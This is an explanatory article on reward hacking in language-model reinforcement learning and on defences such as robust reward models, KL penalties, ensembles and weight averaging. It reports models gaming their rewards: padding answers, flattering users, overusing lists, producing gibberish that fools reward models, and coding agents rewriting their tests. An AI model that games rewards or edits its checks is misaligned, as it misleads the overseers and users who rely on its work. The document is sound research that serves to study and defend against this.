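# Robust reward models and multiple objectives as defences against reward hacking in language model training

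## Proxy rewards and how language models exploit them

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *true reward* is the standard by which the designers would like to judge a response. Nobody observes it in full, because that would take a careful and competent judge for every response. Training therefore uses a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the true one.

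*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases ranging from padded answers and flattery of the user's opinions to coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. One family of defences tries to make the scoring model harder to exploit, and another scores each response on several criteria at once. Which of them can help depends on where the proxy went wrong, which in turn depends on how developers build it.

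### From comparisons to a reward model

For open-ended tasks the usual proxy is a *reward model*, a second language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers make one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. They then train it on comparisons between responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, that labellers in OpenAI's early work typically ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs.

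The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of response A to prompt x, the model sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair in which a rater chose A, the loss is

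−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

When the reward model scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. When it scores A two points below B, the loss is 2.13, and training raises A's score and lowers B's.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response leaves it unchanged, so a score of 17 has no meaning on its own, and two reward models trained separately may have different zero points. The loss also covers only the responses that raters saw, so the score for any other text is an extrapolation.

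### Training the policy on the score

The policy now learns to write responses that score well. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the starting policy, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response drawn from π. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average over those same responses of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π₀ would rarely have written. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

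This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting policy writes response B a thousand times less often than response A. For the trained policy to write them equally often, B must outscore A by β times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9β. The penalty thus means that unusual responses need higher scores to become common, but nothing in the formula corrects the scores, so a response can become common because of a high score it doesn't deserve.

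Some developers drop the penalty. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO, an algorithm described below, set β to zero. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues list the openly released OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral among the models whose developers dropped it.

### Automatic checks and rubrics

Developers can do without a reward model when a program can check the answer. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs unit tests on code, and returns 1 or 0. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used such rules for their first large training runs and avoided neural reward models because they feared reward hacking. They added learned preference rewards only in the last stage, for helpfulness and safety. This order makes sense because the checks are exact but narrow. Correct reasoning and a lucky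 guess earn the same reward if both end in the right number, and unit tests do not measure qualities such as tone.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for assessing responses to a prompt, such as "gives the correct dose" or "advises seeing a doctor". A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weighted result becomes the reward. The designers choose the criteria, but the policy can learn to exploit errors the judge tends to make in applying them.

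### GRPO and best-of-n sampling

Much current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage. If a model makes four attempts at a coding problem and one passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, and the others get −0.58 each. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

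Dividing by the standard deviation can encourage reward hacking by amplifying small errors in the reward. Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.0. The advantages are again +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for each of the others. If the answers are equally good and the extra 0.1 is an unearned bonus for bullet points, the policy receives as strong a push towards bullet points as it did towards working code. The developers of OLMo 3 left out the division to avoid inflating advantages on prompts where the rewards hardly vary.

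A proxy reward can also steer a model's output without any training. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers like the method because it is simple and because they can control how strongly they optimise the proxy by changing n. Suppose one response in a thousand is worthless but outscores all the others. With the same reward model, the user sees such a response 0.1% of the time when n = 1, about 1.6% when n = 16, and about 63% when n = 1,000.

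### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

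Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts.

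That result depends on the robot having just eight options, one for each set of rooms. If it can act at random, the reversal returns. A robot that always cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1, and one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten gets 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often the policy does each thing. When those frequencies can vary freely, two linear functions that never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders must be the same up to scale and a constant. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered. For a finite list of policies, by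 contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

A language model is a random policy with finely adjustable probabilities, so the discouraging half of the result applies. No improvement to the proxy short of perfection can by itself guarantee that hacking won't occur, but this doesn't prove that training on a proxy must go wrong. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if a bad change of policy exists anywhere, even if training would never find it, and a reversal of a millionth of a point counts the same as a disaster. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts excellent policies with low proxy scores, although training is unlikely to reach them and missing them does no harm. The paper acknowledges that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Experiments are needed to determine how much hacking a given proxy allows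 under a given amount of training.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. This definition is easier to test because it describes an event rather than a possibility, but it sets a high bar. A model that gains proxy reward by doubling the length of its answers without changing their quality does not meet the definition, because its true reward has not fallen.

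### Estimation error and specification error

A reward model can depart from the true reward at two points. Let h(x, y) be the score that a perfect predictor of the raters' judgements would give. Then

proxy − true reward = (proxy − h) + (h − true reward).

The first bracket is *estimation error*, which arises when the reward model fails to predict the judgements it was trained to predict, typically on unfamiliar responses. The second is *specification error*, which arises when the judgements leave out or misstate what the designers want. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters can reduce estimation error but not specification error.

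Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, provide a pure case of estimation error. They tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. It gave answers written by GPT-5 an average score of 17.5. They then used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text, and found strings of repeated fragments and mixed languages that averaged 33.6 with one version of their method and 43.8 with another. No rater asked for such text, and anyone can see that it is gibberish. Random strings averaged −3.4, so the reward model does not overrate all unfamiliar text, and the high-scoring strings are rare exceptions. The experiment had no KL penalty and deliberately moved the search outside natural language, so it shows that large errors exist, but not that ordinary training would find these particular ones.

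The standard example of specification error is a preference for longer answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and model judges on multilingual data, model judges picked the longer answer about 60% of the time when the lengths differed by 40 to 100 words, and humans did so slightly more often. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found the preference weakest among experts, and the ratings of crowd workers suggested that they did little fact-checking. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated answers with several minor factual errors above answers that were correct but short. Even a reward model that predicted such judges perfectly would reward padding. Some of the preference is legitimate, and it is an error only when the extra words add nothing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preference should be independent of length at all,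 since thorough answers run longer and users sometimes ask for detail.

A reward model's preference for lists is harder to classify as estimation error or specification error. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed almost only in structure, and the models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time. Fresh raters who judged the same controlled pairs liked structure about as much as the models did. The models departed from the majority of raters on only about 15% of these pairs, and those departures are estimation error. On the other pairs the models agreed with the majority, which is specification error wherever the raters chose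 a list that served the reader worse than a paragraph. Jargon looks much the same in the training data, where raters chose the jargon-laden answer 54.4% of the time, but on controlled pairs the reward models contradicted the majority more than half the time. The training data alone could not have revealed this difference between structure and jargon.

The distinction between specification and estimation errors also applies to other proxies. Unit tests involve almost no estimation, since a program either passes or fails. Problems arise when the tests omit a case or the model can edit them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates the first fault, a flawed reward signal, from the second, an under-constrained environment, because developers repair the first by changing what they reward and the second by fixing the environment. Both count as specification errors here. A rubric can have specification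 and estimation errors at once, since its list of criteria may omit something important and the judge may misread whether a response meets a criterion.

Most work on robust reward models aims to reduce estimation error. Averaging the scores of several reward models, or using the lowest score, helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same raters' judgments will all have learned the same preference for long responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for poor responses that a reward model overrates and add them to its training data, which also reduces estimation error. Training a reward model to ignore a feature such as length can correct a specification error as well, because the designers overrule their raters on that feature. This works only if the designers thought of the feature and are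 right that it should not count.

Using several objectives is meant to reduce specification error. If raters favour long answers, for example, a separate reward for accuracy can supply what their ratings left out. Each added reward is itself a proxy with its own errors. Penalties for detected hacking also add something the original reward omitted, but they work only as well as the detector. Caps on the reward and limits on how far the policy may move, such as the KL penalty, help against both kinds of error by restricting how much the policy can gain from the errors that remain, but they do not correct them.

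## How to tell whether a defence reduces reward hacking

Papers proposing a defence usually compare a training run that uses it with one that doesn't, and report that the defended policy ends up better. Whether that policy also hacks less depends on how reward changes over the whole run. When a policy trains against an imperfect proxy, true reward typically rises to a peak and then falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call the stage after the peak *overoptimisation*. A defence can change the true reward curve in four ways, and papers often report each of them as less reward hacking.

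The most valuable change is a higher peak in true reward, because the best policy reached during training is then better than any that the undefended run produced. With a later peak, developers can train for longer, or let the policy move further from its starting point, before true reward begins to drop. Developers cannot observe true reward, so they do not know when to stop. A smaller fall after the peak reduces the loss if they train too long, but it does not improve the best policy. A defence may also only slow training down, so that the policy goes through the same good and bad stages later.

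A defence can appear to reduce reward hacking when it only slows training. Suppose that, without a defence, true reward peaks at step 500 and has lost half its gain by step 1,000. A defence that only halves the speed of learning would reach the same peak at step 1,000. At that step, the defended run would show twice the gain of the undefended run, but stopping the undefended run at step 500 would have achieved the same gain.

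Reward models can cause this kind of slowdown. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever a reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper's lower bound on the time needed to raise true reward by a fixed amount grows as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times longer. A defence that narrows the gaps between scores may therefore delay hacking only because it slows all learning. To rule this out, researchers can run both policies until true reward has clearly peaked and compare the heights of the peaks, which do not depend on speed.

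### The gold-judge experiment

Such comparisons need a measure of true reward at many points in training, and having people judge enough responses is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a *gold judge*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters whose scores were defined as the true reward. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold judge.

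Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and let R(d) be the gain in gold reward. The researchers found that these curves fitted well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward rises and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for n = 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it on new data up to n = 60,000.

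With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve for reinforcement learning has slope a − b − b·log d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1) = e^1.5, or about 4.5. Gold reward peaks there at b·d, or about 1.8. It returns to zero where log d = a/b, at d = e^2.5, or about 12.2, and beyond that the policy is worse than the initial policy. The peak and the return to zero correspond to KL divergences of about 20 and 148.

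If a better proxy lowers b to 0.3, the peak moves out to d = 10.3 and rises to 3.1. But a smaller b does not always mean a better policy. Suppose a defence only stretches the curve, so that each height is reached at twice the distance. The new curve has the same form, with a = 0.64 and b halved to 0.2. It peaks at d = 9.0, but the peak height is still 1.8, so the best policy is no better.

In the experiments, larger proxies gave later and higher peaks. With reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, and b fell smoothly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using a 6-billion-parameter policy instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one reduced the gain from optimisation, because the larger policy started out better, but barely moved the peak.

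In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without changing quality, and a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. The same caution applies to defences that affect how a policy changes during training. In the same experiments, the KL penalty affected gold reward much as early stopping did.

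The fall in gold reward is also evidence about the proxy's errors. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed and equal in variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores would then select partly for noise, so on average gold reward would rise by only half as much as proxy reward, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors that grow as the policy leaves the range of responses the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better within that range, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

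The rise and fall also appear when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often GPT-4 preferred their summaries to human-written ones. When they let the policy move far from its starting point, quality often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the evidence for a peak and a decline is much stronger than for the exact formula.

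### How much more data can help

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one in a simplified model. Each possible response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The starting policy chooses among them without knowing their rewards. If developers have M comparisons and keep the KL divergence below K, the average gain of any policy they can train satisfies

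gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain in reward. The first comes from the KL budget. Picking the best of n random responses uses a little less than log n of KL divergence, and the best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A budget of K therefore allows a gain of about σ√(2K), and the proof shows that no other way of using the budget can achieve more. The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so a policy's expected reward from those is only average. Even with the exact reward of every response in the data, the policy could do no better than choose the best of about 2pM normal draws, which gives σ√(2 log(2pM)).

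Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to the lower of the two ceilings. If the comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, they give the full ranking of those responses, and the policy can pick the best relevant one that the KL budget allows. For large M and K, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of that ceiling, so the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K).

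Logarithms grow slowly, so adding data helps only a little. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, and multiplies the data ceiling by √2, a 41% increase. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion, adds 22%. The result also suggests setting the KL budget near log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data unused, and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors in the proxy.

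To test the rule, the researchers used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M) and recorded the highest gold reward each reached with best-of-n sampling, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies with noise-free labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for these proxies don't distinguish between log M and √log M. The noise-free results for the larger proxies favoured √log M. Even if the gain grew in proportion to log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only double it.

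In this model, the data ceiling holds however developers turn the comparisons into a reward model. A more robust reward model trained on the same comparisons could bring the policy closer to the ceiling but could not raise the ceiling. The theory treats the reward of each response as independent of the rest. Real reward models start from pretrained language models and can apply what they learn about one response to similar ones, so the limit may apply less strictly to them. The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance. Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during training would add b·d·log k to the gain if a and b stayed constant, but they did not test this. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with human preferences or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

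### Gold judges and human judgement

A gold-judge experiment treats the gold judge's score as the true reward, so every error in it is an estimation error. If the gold judge favours padded answers, a policy that learns to pad raises its gold reward, and the experiment counts this as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name the absence of specification error as the main limitation of their work. A defence that succeeds in a gold-judge experiment has therefore been tested only against estimation error.

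The gold judge may also share estimation errors with the proxy. Researchers usually make the judge much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size difference imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. But a large model and a small one can have the same weakness, especially if they learned from similar data. Gao and colleagues warned that correlations between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to people. In some experiments, the data clearly overlap. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, reports results on the UltraFeedback dataset using a gold judge that had learned from UltraFeedback.

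For some tasks, researchers can replace the gold judge with a program. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. Both a reward model and a rule-based check graded every attempt during training, but the policy learned only from the reward model. *SeekJudge* then compares how much the pass rate rose under each, subtracting the rise under the rules from the rise under the reward model. Over 75 training steps, the difference averaged 25.0 percentage points for a reward model called CUAJudge, 4.2 for SeekJudge and 2.9 for OS-Themis. OS-Themis had the smallest difference, but the pass rate under OS-Themis itself rose by only 7.9 points, so the policy improved less by either measure. Readers need both pass rates because a small difference can mean either little hacking or little learning.

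*SpecBench* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents, using some tests that the agent can see and others that are hidden from it. Both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests distinguished them. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but every model had a gap. Hidden tests are harder to exploit than visible ones, but they can also omit something that users need.

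The most direct check is to have people judge the trained policy's answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained copies of a language model with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two anonymous answers. Using human votes avoids errors that two reward models might share, but not errors that people make, such as favouring padded answers.

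### Reward model benchmarks as predictors

Training a policy to test each reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often use reward model benchmarks instead. The original RewardBench shows a reward model two responses and counts how often it gives the better one a higher score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the task harder by offering one good response and three bad ones. Its 1,865 prompts cover areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety.

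The benchmark's scores predict results well for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt on seven standard tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and test performance was 0.87. They also tried 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, where they could use the scores only to identify the poor ones. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers barely improved the policy, because the researchers had built them from a different base model than the policy or trained them on different prompts.

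Malik and colleagues reported the best policy saved during each run, so their results show peak quality but not how far quality fell afterwards. Reward models that look equivalent in this comparison could still differ greatly in how much they degrade the policy if training continues.

Other experiments also found weaker predictions for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold judge for the other nine. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, and proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three kinds of reward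 model performed about equally with best-of-n, but two of them led to a rapid decline under reinforcement learning. Best-of-n is the easier test for a defence because it chooses only among responses that the starting policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make rare responses common.

Among strong reward models, a higher benchmark score may not predict a better trained policy. Frick and colleagues found that the RewardBench scores of the top reward models correlated negatively with human votes for the policies trained with them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RewardBench scores track quality overall, but that a reward model's vulnerability to hacking matters more for the result. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable.

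Newer benchmarks have not clearly solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), one of the successors listed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), tests whether a reward model can follow a particular user's wishes. Its rankings correlated at 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, which was better than two rival benchmarks but still weak. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, reached a correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 on the same task. PRMB measured success by similarity to a human counsellor's replies.

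The link is weak partly because a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training keeps producing new ones. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that researchers should test a reward model on the responses that appear during training. In an extreme case, the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 overrated the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. Razin and colleagues add that a reward model can give clearly different rewards to one policy's responses but nearly identical rewards to another's, so no score for the reward model alone can predict how well it will train a given policy.

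A reward model can also choose the right response for a bad reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. The researchers trained a policy with each, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. Quality on tests of science, coding and instruction following kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B. Among the correct choices, the stated reasons did not match a reference explanation in 20.1% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 36.7% for RRM-32B. A typical mismatch was to prefer a kind reply to an upset user because it contained a bulleted list. A reward model that does this passes the benchmark as long as the good answers also contain lists, but a policy trained with it can learn to write lists without being kind.

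Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the reward model's reasons for it also matched a reference explanation. Across their reward models, this stricter score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.92 with the quality of the trained policy, against 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, so the one policy that collapsed could account for much of the difference. The stricter score also relies on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them.

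## Averaging and pessimism over several reward models

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to unfamiliar ones. An *ensemble* uses this by combining the scores of several reward models, its members, into one reward. If one member scores a bad response too highly but the others don't, the combined score can stay low, so the policy gains little from writing that response.

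Four rules for combining the members' scores are common. The *mean* averages the scores, the *median* takes the middle one, and the *minimum* takes the lowest. *Mean minus standard deviation* subtracts a measure of the scores' spread from their average. The last two rules are *pessimistic* because they lower a response's score when members disagree about it.

Suppose three reward models score three responses, and the ordinary one is really the best.

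| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.92 |
| Fools one model | 4.5, 0.2, 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| Fools all three | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.92 |

The mean ranks the response that one model overrates above the ordinary one, because the score of 4.5 outweighs the two lower ones. The pessimistic rules put it far below the ordinary response, and the median puts it slightly below. But every rule gives first place to the response that all three models overrate, because there is no disagreement between their scores to penalise.

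Every rule except the mean requires the members to share a zero point, which separately trained reward models may not do. Under the minimum rule, a member that scored everything five points lower than the rest would always supply the minimum, so the ensemble would behave like that member alone. The mean is unaffected because a constant shift in one member's scores changes the average equally for all responses to a prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed the mismatch by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

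The minimum overrates a response only if every member overrates it. If each of five members independently overrates one poor response in ten, the minimum overrates only one in 100,000. But if one poor response in a hundred has a feature that leads all five to overrate it, the minimum overrates at least one in a hundred, and adding more members of the same kind would not help. The minimum can also score an excellent response too low if the response is unusual and the members disagree about it.

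### Two experiments with different conclusions

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested these ideas with a gold judge of 7 billion parameters. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data and differing only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Besides the mean and the minimum, the researchers tried the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily than the standard deviation.

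With best-of-n sampling, the pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. The mean also showed none when the labels were clean, but it overoptimised when a quarter of them were wrong. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than with single reward models on clean labels and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. These figures compare scores at the largest n, after single models had begun to overoptimise, so they include both any gain in peak reward and the fall that the ensemble avoided.

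The fall in gold reward was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, for which the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that predates GRPO. The pessimistic rules reduced the fall but did not prevent it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean score, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some members overrated. When the researchers used a variance penalty, the variance grew by about 20%.

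Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and made their reward models more varied. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

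The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy in judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run also scored each other's top choices too highly, so models that differ only in fine-tuning seed share many errors.

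The ensembles improved the results. With best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Ensembles using the mean rule reached 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have had some of the same errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on those comparisons. It also rated the ensembles above single models, but it detected more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the first judge had.

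The researchers then measured what the trained policies wrote. After training for helpfulness with an ensemble, policies wrote about 50% of their answers in list format, versus about 8% in the comparison data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. Policies trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

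In the preference data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, and preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The reward models turned these weak or absent tendencies into strong ones, in the same direction. Suppose five models learn to add between 0.010 and 0.012 points for each extra word. For a summary 300 words longer than any in the data, they add between 3.0 and 3.6 points. Their scores for the extra length differ by at most 0.6, and taking the lowest still adds 3.0. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles generally estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning can take a policy.

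This analysis used only the mean rule, and only three of the five members led to lists as often as the ensemble did, so a pessimistic rule might have made lists somewhat less common. It would have had less scope to limit length, because summaries grew much longer under every member.

The two papers agree that ensembles beat single reward models and work best alongside a KL penalty. Their conclusions differ largely because they tested ensembles on different errors. Randomly flipped labels follow no consistent pattern, and they made ensemble members disagree much more from the start of training, so the pessimistic rules had more disagreement to penalise. Human raters can have consistent habits, which all members learn.

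The papers also measured hacking differently. A gold judge misses any hack that it also scores highly, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists and words directly. The gold-judge study stopped training after 3,000 steps, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence. They argue that a policy observed partway through training may not yet have learned the best way to exploit its reward. Ensemble variety cannot explain why the papers' conclusions differ, because the one with more optimistic conclusions used the less varied ensembles.

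### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times as much memory and computation to score each response as a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by combining several reward models into one. They fine-tuned the models from the same pretrained model, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and the checkpoint from which each run began, and then averaged each weight across them. The combined model is the same size as one of the originals and scores a response in a single pass.

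Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly, because each may store the same skill in different places. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough for averaging to work. In tests with pairs of reward models, the averaged model's accuracy was at least the mean of the pair's accuracies. Reward models from separate pretraining runs can't be merged this way, although in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues they made better ensembles than models that shared a pretraining run.

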